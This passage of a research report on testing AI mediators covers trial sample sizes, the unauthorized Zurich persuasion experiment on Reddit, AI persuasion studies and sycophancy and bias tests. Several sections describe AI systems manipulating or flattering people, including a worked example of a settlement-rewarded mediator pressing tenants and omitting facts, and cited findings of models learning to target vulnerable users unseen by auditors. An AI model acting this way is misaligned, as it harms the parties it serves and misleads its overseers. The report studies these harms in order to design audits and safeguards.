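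Compliance is easier to check because court records show who returned for enforcement, even if nobody answers the survey. However, the records don't include people who gave up on collecting their money without going back to court.

### How many disputes a trial needs

To compare two arms on a yes-or-no outcome, the number of disputes needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

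Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates in the two arms. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power).

In Hale and Gratch's experiment, 58% of disputes ended in impasse with a novice mediator and 47.3% with the AI. If those were the true rates, a trial would need

n = 7.84 × (0.2436 + 0.2493) / 0.107² ≈ 340 disputes per arm

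The experiment had only 50 disputes in one arm and 55 in the other, so it had about a 20% chance of finding a significant difference. The rate without a mediator was 54.2%. Detecting a smaller fall, to 47.3%, would take about 820 disputes per arm, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

These figures treat every dispute as independent. Disputes with the same mediator aren't, because a very good or very bad mediator affects all of them. The formula for the extra disputes needed is

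Multiplier = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of disputes per mediator and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between mediators. In Kenya, where about 42% of cases reach agreement, the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome is 0.42 × 0.58 ≈ 0.244. Farabi and colleagues' estimate of 11 points implies a variance between mediators of 0.11² ≈ 0.012, so ρ is about 0.05. The table applies this to an arm that would otherwise need 340 disputes.

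| Disputes per professional | Multiplier | Disputes needed | Professionals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 340 | 340 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 408 | 82 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 663 | 34 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 1,173 | 24 |

It is better to recruit many professionals for a few disputes each, because a trial with three excellent mediators and 400 disputes would mostly measure the skill of those three rather than that of professionals in general.

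### Better, or no worse

A superiority test asks whether one arm does better than another. A non-inferiority test asks whether the AI is worse than the professionals by more than a margin chosen in advance. Each supports a different claim:

| Comparison | Test | Claim if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and no mediator | Superiority | These professionals help |
| AI and no mediator | Superiority | The AI helps people who would otherwise have no mediator |
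| AI and professional | Non-inferiority | The AI is at most slightly worse than a typical professional |
| AI and professional | Superiority | The AI is better than a typical professional |
| Professional with AI and professional alone | Superiority | The AI improves professionals' work |

If the margin is five points and the 95% confidence interval for the AI's success rate minus the professionals' runs from −3 to +7, the AI has passed the non-inferiority test but has not been shown to be better. An interval from +1 to +9 would show that it is both non-inferior and better, and one from −8 to +4 would show neither. Failing to find a significant difference is not by itself evidence that two mediators are equally good, since a small enough trial will miss almost any difference.

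The margin has to be smaller than the benefit that professionals provide. If they succeed in only eight more disputes out of 100 than the parties would alone, a margin of ten points would let an AI pass even if it did worse than no mediator. A margin of four points would preserve half of the benefit. If the true success rate is 50% in both arms, this needs

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.04² = 2,450 disputes per arm

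If each professional handled five disputes, the two arms that use professionals would need 2,940 disputes each, and the whole trial would need about 10,800. Maryland's District Court held 840 sessions in fiscal year 2024, so the trial would need many courts or many years. A ten-point margin would reduce the total to about 1,700 disputes, but it would be hard to justify when the average benefit of human mediation seems so small.

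Non-inferiority is also easier to show in a careless trial. If half of the people in every arm secretly get their advice from the same chatbot, the arms will have similar results whether or not the AI is a good mediator. The arm without a mediator helps to detect this. If the professionals don't do better than no mediator, matching them is little evidence that the AI is a good mediator.

### From simulation to serious disputes

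Researchers should test an AI mediator on simulated disputants before trying it on 10,000 real disputes. Simulation costs little and can find obvious failures, such as revealing a secret one side shared in a private caucus or pressing for a deal that is worse than walking away. If a failure never occurs in 3,000 independent runs, its true rate in such runs is probably below 0.1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is about three divided by the number of runs. Real people may provoke failures that simulated ones don't, and the language models that judge the conversations can miss failures.

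The next step would be role plays in which two people negotiate for real money, with professional mediators in one arm of the trial. The researchers can assign each side's priorities, so they know exactly what every agreement is worth. These trials are also the right place to test whether the AI talks people into bad deals, because the researchers can compensate anyone who loses money.

Low-stakes disputes could follow, with a human mediator who watches the AI's sessions and can take over. In every arm, both parties could have a week to cancel an agreement without giving a reason. This would protect them and provide an early measure of regret.

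The trial should take on employment, family and large commercial disputes last, with the AI assisting a professional at first. Success in deposit disputes doesn't show that a system can recognise when someone is afraid of the person they are negotiating with. The AI-only arm should exclude disputes that involve violence or abuse.

An independent board should monitor the results and have the power to stop the trial. Some events should pause it immediately, such as the AI passing on a secret or threatening someone. For others, such as a higher rate of regret among weaker parties, the researchers need to set a threshold in advance. If they checked five times at the usual 5% level and stopped at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive would rise to about 14%. The standard solution is to require much stronger evidence at the early checks. It makes sense to require less evidence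 to stop for harm than to declare success, since hurting participants by continuing a harmful trial is worse than losing time by ending a safe one.

### Consent and the r/changemyview experiment

The clearest example of how not to test a persuasive AI comes from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users (Ho, 2025) where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) describes how University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them but didn't tell the users or moderators about the experiment until afterwards.

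404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the AI also posted under false identities, including a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counselor. In one version of the experiment, the researchers tailored the comments to each user's characteristics. The Decoder counts 1,783 comments in total and gives the tailored version's success rate as 18%. According to iAfrica, the AI's comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's in a draft of the findings, measured by how often users marked their view as changed. The researchers had also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

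The university's ethics committee had warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the researchers did not follow the recommendations and that their leader received a formal warning. The researchers decided not to publish the results, so the experiment put users at risk for almost no scientific benefit.

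The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. Their best argument is that people behave differently when they know they are in a study. The moderators replied, in a statement Willison quotes, that it is "not necessary to experiment on non-consenting human subjects". The moderators are right about mediation. Courts already ask people whether they want to mediate, so researchers can ask for consent at the same point, and someone deceived into a settlement may lose money or time with their children.

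Before agreeing to take part, both parties should know that the trial is an experiment, that an AI may mediate, and who will read what they say in private. Either should be able to refuse without the judge finding out. Requiring consent will make the sample less representative, because people who distrust AI will refuse more often. The researchers can estimate how much this matters by recording the kinds of disputes in which a party refuses.

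Debriefing is enough for some role plays, such as Hale and Gratch's, which an ethics board classed as minimal risk. In a real dispute, debriefing can't undo an agreement that someone has signed and paid for. If researchers find during follow-up that the AI told a party something false, they should tell that party at once and pay for a lawyer to reopen the settlement.

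## Experiments on AI persuasion and pressure to settle

Unlike the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment, participants in most persuasion studies agree to take part and are paid to talk to a chatbot, usually about politics. None of these studies involves a mediator. But a mediator that can change what a tenant believes about their chances in court can also change what settlement the tenant will sign, so the results give some idea of how much influence an AI mediator could have.

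### How persuasive AI is

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a control group. Telling them to provide facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, more than any other strategy, including storytelling and appeals to moral values.

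The extra persuasion came with lower accuracy. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a system with all the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Lying didn't seem to help, because a model told to make up facts was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. An AI mediator that is good at changing minds could therefore often misstate the law, even if its developer never wanted it to deceive anyone.

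Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points. That seems to conflict with *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), in which 820 people debated either GPT-4 or each other. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, the odds that they moved towards its position were 82% higher than with a human opponent. Without the information, the odds were 21% higher, which could be chance. But each condition had only 150 debates, so the true figure for the personalised version could be anywhere from 26% to 161%. The larger study is a better guide to how much personalisation adds.

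### AI against people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with motivated human persuaders. These people included the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat.

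| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Best crowd workers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The researchers found no individual who was reliably more persuasive than the AI. Its advantage seems to come mainly from volume. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Limiting message length might therefore be an easy safeguard in mediation, where angry people have little patience for long messages anyway.

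People were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Disputants' own impressions may therefore be almost useless for judging whether a mediator is honest.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human persuaders using quiz questions that had a right answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and persuaders earned money for steering them towards an answer that was sometimes wrong. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% when humans argued for it. Quiz takers answered 70% of questions correctly on their own and 55% when Claude was misleading them.

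Claude's lead over people started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. DeepSeek-V3 was not significantly more persuasive than people overall, although it was better at misleading participants. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that results vary widely between studies, largely because of context. AI's lead may therefore be larger or smaller in a dispute over money than in a political argument.

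### Changing minds and getting signatures

The effects of persuasion fade over time. In the 2025 study, about 40% of the opinion change GPT-4o produced remained after a month. Five to ten months after the debater study, the AI's effect on participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

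This is not very reassuring for a mediator, because a settlement remains binding after the belief behind it has faded. Someone who is convinced for one afternoon that their case is hopeless may sign an agreement that binds them for years.

An AI mediator may be able to get a disputant to settle without convincing them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions and donate to charity. In the second of their two experiments, a short conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed the most opinions weren't the ones that got the most signatures. Presenting facts worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective way to get people to sign. Approaches such as helping people plan how they would act, or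 moving from small commitments to larger ones, got more signatures.

One experiment had only 15 versions and the other had eight, so the researchers could have missed a moderate link between the two effects. Still, a questionnaire about whether the mediator changed disputants' minds could easily miss pressure that got them to sign.

### Why a mediator is different from a debater

A mediator is supposed to be neutral, so the parties have less reason to be on guard than they would with a debater, whose side is known. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that short messages suggesting ChatGPT was biased against a participant's political party made it 28% less effective at correcting the participant's mistaken beliefs. An AI mediator that looks neutral but isn't could therefore be more persuasive than an open opponent making the same arguments.

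A mediator also learns things in caucus that a debater doesn't know, such as a party's deadline and the least they would accept. Personalisation had a small effect in political conversations, but this offers little reassurance about mediators, because those systems had only details such as a person's age, politics and initial opinion. A mediator that knows a tenant would take $800 can disadvantage the tenant without any clever wording, by never asking the landlord for more.

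In private sessions, the mediator also controls what each side learns about the other. If it wrongly tells the tenant that the landlord is ready for court, nobody is there to correct it, as an opponent could in a debate. After quiz takers recognized that an AI had argued for a wrong answer, they followed Claude's advice 61% of the time instead of 73%. A tenant who never sees the landlord's messages may not notice a false claim, and so may have no reason to become more cautious.

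Finally, a debater has to move people towards a particular conclusion, while a mediator rewarded only for agreement can succeed by moving either side. The side that gives in more readily will usually be easier to move.

### How rewarding settlement could hurt the weaker party

In the previous section's dispute over a deposit, the likely judgment was $1,200. After legal costs, refusing to settle was worth $1,000 to the tenant and cost the landlord $1,400, so both would gain from any payment in between. But suppose the tenant asks for at least $1,200 and the landlord, who has been through many such disputes, won't pay more than $800. A system trained only to produce settlements could learn to press the tenant as follows:

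1. Both sides tell the mediator their limits in caucus. The tenant also admits to being short of money and afraid of going to court.
2. The mediator sends each side private messages to close the $400 gap. Over many disputes, each message lowers the average tenant's minimum by $80 but raises the average landlord's maximum by only $20.
3. Five messages to the tenant are enough to close the gap. Closing it from the landlord's side takes 20, and many landlords leave before then.
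4. Training reinforces whatever tends to come before a settlement, so the system sends more warnings to tenants. It may also learn to leave out facts that would encourage them, such as the landlord's lack of photographs of the damage.
5. The tenant signs for $800, which is $200 less than refusing was worth.

This can happen without anyone intending it, and sending both sides the same number of messages wouldn't prevent it. After four messages each, their limits would meet at $880, still $120 less than the tenant would have got by refusing.

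Suppose two hypothetical mediators each handle 100 such disputes, none of which would settle without help. One explains the likely judgment to both sides and settles 60 disputes for $1,200 each. The other presses tenants to settle and resolves 80 for $800 each. The rest go to court.

| | No mediator | Explains the likely judgment | Presses the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes settled | 0 | 60 | 80 |
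| Tenant's average result | $1,000 | $1,120 | $840 |
| Landlord's average cost | $1,400 | $1,280 | $920 |
| Average joint gain | $0 | $240 | $320 |

Pressing tenants raises the settlement rate by 20 percentage points but leaves them $160 worse off on average than if they had all refused. It also produces a larger joint gain, because fewer disputes go to court. A developer who rewarded the system for joint gains instead of settlements would therefore still get a mediator that presses tenants.

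Some evidence from simulations supports parts of this mechanism. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes models trained to get good feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. If an AI mediator manipulated people in 2% of its cases, an auditor who read 50 random transcripts would have a 36% chance of missing them all.

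In Chen and colleagues' simulated mediations, making one randomly chosen party accommodating raised the settlement rate from 82% to 88%, but average satisfaction fell slightly, from 54.8 to 54.2 out of 100. Making one party competitive cut the settlement rate to 29%. A mediator rewarded for settlements therefore has good reason to look for the party who will yield. But the researchers set the parties' styles in advance, so these results don't show that a mediator can make someone more accommodating.

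### Where influence becomes manipulation

Mediators are supposed to influence people. In reality testing, they ask a party to think through what would happen without a settlement. In reframing, they restate a position or accusation so that it is easier to discuss. Both techniques can change what a party will accept, and often they should.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish rational persuasion, manipulation and coercion by how the influence works. Rational persuasion is open about its goals and gives people relevant facts and sound reasons to weigh. Manipulation gets around or weakens their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Coercion restricts the choices people have. On this view, someone tricked into a good deal has still been wronged. A mediator may also persuade someone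 honestly and still leave them with a bad deal.

For mediation, these definitions suggest four tests:

- **Truth:** Is the statement accurate, and is the mediator as certain as it sounds?
- **Openness:** Would the message still work if the mediator explained why it was sending it?
- **Even-handedness:** Would the other side hear the same thing if the evidence pointed the other way?
- **Freedom:** Can the party refuse, take more time or ask a lawyer without being punished for it?

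The table applies them to four common techniques.

| Technique | Legitimate | Manipulative | Check in the transcript | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality testing | Asking what evidence the tenant would show a judge | Saying the tenant will lose when the case is strong | Compare the prediction with independent lawyers' estimates | Give the tenant those estimates and ask if they would still sign |
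| Reframing | Restating "he's a thief" as "you want your deposit back" | Restating a legal claim as hurt feelings | See whether each claim survives the restatement | Ask whether the mediator understood the claim |
| Reporting the other side's position | Passing on an offer the landlord has authorised | Saying the landlord won't move after the landlord has hinted otherwise | Compare it with the landlord's private messages | With the landlord's consent, show the tenant what the landlord said |
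| Setting a deadline | Giving the real court date | Inventing an offer that expires tonight | Check the date and who set it | Ask whether the tenant felt rushed, and count cancellations |

Some ordinary techniques are harder to classify. Wei and colleagues based their AI mediator's strategies partly on Chinese manuals for human mediators. In one example, the mediator tells a party that accepting a point "shows you're a sensible and reasonable person". The praise may be kind, but it can also make refusing the next proposal feel unreasonable. In another, the mediator tells a husband there is no need to dwell on who is right or wrong. That could help a couple who want to stay together, but it would harm someone whose legal claim depends on who was at fault.

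Counting suspicious phrases isn't enough to detect manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues studied 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, while a comparison group read cards that also favoured one side. In the policy conversations, a language model searched Gemini's messages for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of messages when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given a hidden goal but told not to deceive.

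Both versions changed more policy opinions than the cards did, but the more manipulative version did not do significantly better than the other. A mediator could therefore use few manipulative tactics and still have a lot of influence. The results differed by subject and country, though. On investments, for example, explicit instructions to manipulate made Gemini better at strengthening people's existing views.

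An auditor could learn more by comparing each party's concessions with the strength of their case. If a mediator honestly helps parties judge whether their expectations are realistic, people with weak evidence should concede more than people with strong evidence. If concessions depend mostly on who is tired, anxious or without a lawyer, something is probably wrong. But someone who urgently needs money may sensibly accept less, so the auditor would also need to check how similar people fared with other mediators or with none.

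### Reasons to doubt the danger

Subtle persuasion seems to have very little effect in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, it spent eight weeks quietly arguing against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved people's opinions by 0.36.

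One reason is that 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the argument. That wouldn't protect disputants, who come to a mediator to talk about their dispute. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who did encounter the argument moved by only 0.068 standard deviations, so an occasional hint from a mediator might have little effect too. Users of the covert version also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A mediator that pressed people hard enough to influence them might lose their trust in the same way.

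People may also be harder to influence when a decision costs them real money than when they are asked to sign a petition. The researchers who tested the debaters also found that, compared with a non-political chat, AI increased charity donations by about 21 pence per person and professional fundraisers increased them by about 7 pence, but people were only giving away part of a £1 bonus. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to borrowers who had missed a payment and found that AI callers were substantially less effective than people. Handing the calls to people after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by people.

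Debt collection resembles settling a dispute more than signing a petition does, so this result deserves a lot of weight. But the calls predate the newest models in the persuasion experiments, and a debt collector doesn't appear neutral the way a mediator does.

No published study seems to show an AI mediator coercing a person into a settlement. In Hale and Gratch's jersey experiment, 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator ended in impasse, so the sellers evidently didn't feel they had to agree. But walking away scored zero points, and no agreement could score less than that. In Bergen and Kraus's experiment, the students whom the AI prepared in private never went on to negotiate. Neither experiment could have shown the harm in the deposit example.

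A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give one person in each pair a guaranteed payment for refusing to settle, and tell half of the AI mediators to maximise settlements and the other half to help each side decide whether to settle. They could count how often those people sign for less than the guaranteed payment. If this happened more often with the mediators told to maximise settlements, the result would show that the instruction can lead people into bad deals.

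## Tests of flattery, bias and manipulation by the parties

Even without pressing anyone to settle, a mediator can be unfair by agreeing with whichever party it is talking to, treating some kinds of people better than others, or letting one party manipulate it. Most of the evidence comes from chatbots that advise one person about a conflict with someone else, which is similar to what an AI mediator does in caucus, when it meets privately with one party.

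### Siding with whoever tells the story

On r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum, people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts whose writers users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models approved of the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

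The matching figure for people is 0%, but only because the researchers selected posts that people had condemned. On ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the asker's actions 39% of the time, still well below the models' rate. These advisers were mostly strangers with little reason to spare the asker's feelings. A friend who heard only one side might have endorsed the asker's actions as often as the models did.

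Cheng and colleagues then tested how this approval affects people. They asked 800 participants to recall a real conflict and discuss it for eight rounds with an AI that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the endorsing AI felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after talking to the critical AI, compared with 50% after talking to the endorsing one.

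Every participant got either approval or criticism, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. An impartial mediator would offer neither, and its effect probably lies between the two.

Participants also rated the endorsing AI's answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. A company that trains its AI mediator on ratings the parties give after each session would therefore probably train it to flatter them.

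### Telling the same story from both sides

A model that clears a writer whom Reddit condemns may have different moral standards from Reddit rather than be flattering the writer. To separate the two, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had cleared and used GPT-4o to rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. In one post, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. Each model read one version at a time and answered only whether the narrator was at fault. GPT-4o cleared both the daughter and the mother, while Gemini cleared only the daughter.

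The models cleared both narrators in 48% of the pairs on average. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Rewriting the stories in the third person, so that nobody in them is the user, barely helped. GPT-4o's rate fell from 40% to 35%, and a larger Llama model's rate didn't fall.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 of these pairs. They compared the consumer apps with the API, which software developers use to access the same models.

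| Model | Cleared both sides, API | Cleared both sides, app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models cleared both sides about twice as often in their apps as through their APIs, while DeepSeek's app did much better than its API. The study can't show which features of the apps are responsible. A company that builds a mediator would normally use the API and add its own instructions, but two flatmates who ask a chatbot to judge their quarrel will probably use the app. The API rates are not clearly better than those of the same companies' older models in the original test, although that test used a larger set of stories.

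These rates probably overstate the problem. Wang (2026) found in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. The models also had only two possible answers, so a model that found neither person at fault would clear both and be counted as flattering them.

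ELEPHANT separately scores ordinary replies for signs of sycophancy, such as acknowledging the user's feelings. *FIGS* (2026), a test that covers longer conversations, argues that this scoring treats warmth as a fault. Its researchers wrote deliberately cold replies that passed ELEPHANT, but most of these replies failed the FIGS check for appropriate validation. Mediators need to acknowledge feelings, so a better test is whether a mediator gives both sides the same account of who did what.

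An AI mediator can also flatter someone by choosing which facts to mention. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined 10,019 conversations about 30 kinds of decision and recorded whether the points a chatbot raised supported or opposed what the participant was already inclined to do. By a separate measure, the ordinary chatbot was more likely to agree than disagree with participants on all 30 kinds of decision. A mediator that tells a tenant only about the evidence against the landlord could leave the tenant overconfident even if every sentence is accurate.

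### Why private sessions make flattery worse

When the mediator meets the tenant in caucus, the landlord isn't there to object if it sides with the tenant. Meeting each party privately resembles giving a model the two versions of a story in ELEPHANT, except that by the second session the mediator has already heard from the other side. Neither ELEPHANT nor Klem and Peters's study gave a model both accounts at once, so an actual mediator, which would hear both, might do better.

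Flattery in caucus can destroy a deal. In the earlier dispute over a deposit, the likely award was $1,200 and going to court would cost each side $200, so any payment between $1,000 and $1,400 would suit both. When their forecasts of the award differ, a settlement is possible only if

tenant's forecast − landlord's forecast ≤ $400

because $400 is what they save between them by staying out of court. Suppose a sympathetic mediator leaves the tenant expecting $1,450 and the landlord expecting to pay only $950. The tenant now wants at least $1,250 and the landlord will pay at most $1,150, so they go to court.

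An auditor could look for this by showing each private session to a different lawyer, asking what award the mediator's remarks imply, and subtracting the figure for the landlord's session from the figure for the tenant's. If the mediator is honest, the gap should be close to zero. A large positive gap suggests that it is flattering both sides, while a large negative one suggests that it is frightening them into settling.

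People also argue with a chatbot that doesn't take their side, and it sometimes gives in. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations and found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Across all topics, the rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. In tests that continued real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic had trained the newer model on simulated conversations of this kind, but can't say how much of the improvement came from that training. It also used its own models to grade the answers.

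Researchers at Penn State and MIT collected two weeks of everyday chatbot conversations from 38 people and found that stored details about a user can make a model more likely to agree with that user. This may be a further problem for an AI mediator that remembers what each party has told it, because it builds up such details separately for each party.

The parties are unlikely to notice when a mediator flatters them. According to Stanford University (2026), participants in experiments rated endorsing and critical AIs as equally objective. Asking the parties whether a mediator was neutral is therefore a poor test of its neutrality.

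### Couples with a bot each

An AI that represents only one person is partisan by design. According to a summary of the same title by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, *Two Bots, One Couple* tested two ways of using AI in couples' disagreements. In one condition, each partner had a surrogate chatbot, and the two bots discussed the conflict with each other. In the other, a single AI mediator summarised both sides.

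| Average rating | Two surrogate bots | One mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the conflict as one side against the other | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Fairness | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Motivation to repair the conflict | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Feeling left out of the process | 4.8 | 2.6 |

One man said he had been rooting for his bot "to win the point" and finally felt he had an ally. Another participant thought the bot had represented them accurately, but felt like a spectator to the relationship. Watching the bots argue helped some people notice how they came across, so surrogate bots may be useful for reflection even if they are a poor way to reach agreement.

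OwnYourAI doesn't report the number of participants or the length of the rating scales, so only the direction of these differences is informative. The differences are still a reason for caution about Forethought's proposal to give each party an AI delegate. They also suggest what could go wrong if a mediator's private sessions make each person feel that the mediator is secretly on their side.

Couples seem more comfortable with a chatbot they share. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), participants often described a shared chatbot as a neutral facilitator, and one thought it could serve as a "sanity check" when an argument threatened to escalate. These comments are evidence that participants trusted a shared chatbot, but not that it was neutral.

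### Changing only who the parties are

Researchers test for bias by changing who is in a conflict and keeping everything else the same. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) uses four versions of each story, one for each combination of male or female narrator and opponent. In one story, the narrator's boyfriend keeps dropping used contact lenses around their home, and the narrator retaliates by dropping them on him. The models tended to view women more favourably when assigning blame, and general leniency didn't fully explain this.

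*Harsher on Male?* (2026) found that models can explain identical misconduct very differently depending on the person's gender. This matters even if the verdict is the same, because a mediator that calls a man's late payments irresponsible but attributes a woman's to stress hints that the man should give way.

Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI, points out in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that even changing the pronouns or tone of a story can reverse a model's advice. Some apparent gender bias may therefore be general instability in the model's advice.

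These studies look at blame and advice, but disputants care most about the terms of a settlement. Yang and Nyarko's experiment is more relevant to terms because an AI proposed improvements to completed deals. Among participants who received a proposal, 66 of 71 men and 67 of 73 women accepted it. But the sample is too small to rule out a large difference, and even equal acceptance rates wouldn't show that the AI treated men and women equally, because women might accept worse offers as readily as men accept better ones.

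Hale and Gratch warn that the models they used to label emotions may take an overly Western perspective. A mediator that misreads anger could step in at the wrong moment or calm the wrong person. The cultural differences in SoCRATES were small, but every party spoke English.

### How to run a swap test

A swap test applies the same idea to a mediator's proposals. Take the deposit dispute again, with a tenant called Anna and a landlord called Mark:

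1. Fix the evidence and both sides' messages up to the point where the mediator proposes terms. Simulated disputants who carried on talking might react to the names themselves, which would confuse the result.
2. Exchange the names and roles, so that Mark is the tenant and Anna is the landlord. Change the pronouns to match but nothing else.
3. Make a second copy of both versions in which the landlord's account comes first. Models can be sensitive to order, as earlier work on summaries of public opinion found.
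4. Run each of the four versions many times, because a model's answers vary. When Klem and Peters ran each pair of stories three times in the apps, the three results matched 91% of the time.
5. Compare the average payment that the mediator proposes in each version.

The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Tenant | Landlord | First account | Proposed payment to tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
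| Anna | Mark | Tenant's | $1,150 |
| Mark | Anna | Tenant's | $1,100 |
| Anna | Mark | Landlord's | $1,050 |
| Mark | Anna | Landlord's | $1,000 |

In this example, a tenant named Anna gets $50 more than one named Mark, whichever account comes first. Tenants with either name get $100 more when their account comes first, so the order of the accounts has twice the effect of the name.

One dispute isn't enough, because a name might matter in one story and not in another. Suppose the difference between the two names has a standard deviation of $150 across disputes. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of $50, a tester needs about

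n = 7.84 × 150² / 50² ≈ 71 disputes

The average bias can be zero even when the names change what people get. This happens if the mediator favours Anna by $200 in half of the disputes and Mark by $200 in the other half. The tester should therefore also check whether swapping the names changes the proposals more than rerunning the same version does.

Testers can adapt the method to ethnicity by choosing different names. Language and dialect are harder to test because someone has to rewrite the party's messages without changing their content. Wang found that automated rewriting easily loses details, so a person should check every version.

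A mediator can pass a swap test and still be unfair. If it favours landlords whatever their names are, swapping the names Anna and Mark will not change its proposals. To detect this, the tester would have to compare its proposals with independent lawyers' estimates of what a court would award.

### Parties who game the mediator

The parties may try to make the mediator unfair, most simply by lying about what they want. In the earlier bargaining examples, one side got better terms by lying, while exaggeration by both sides prevented a sale that would have suited both.

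Benchmarks could measure how much a mediator rewards such lies. The researchers would give a simulated disputant fixed priorities, run the dispute once with honest answers and once with false ones, and calculate

Gain from lying = U(terms after lying) − U(terms after honesty)

where U is what the terms are worth under the disputant's real priorities. Bargaining theory suggests that no mediator can always hold this gain to zero without losing some good deals. It is most useful for comparing mediators that settle similar numbers of disputes.

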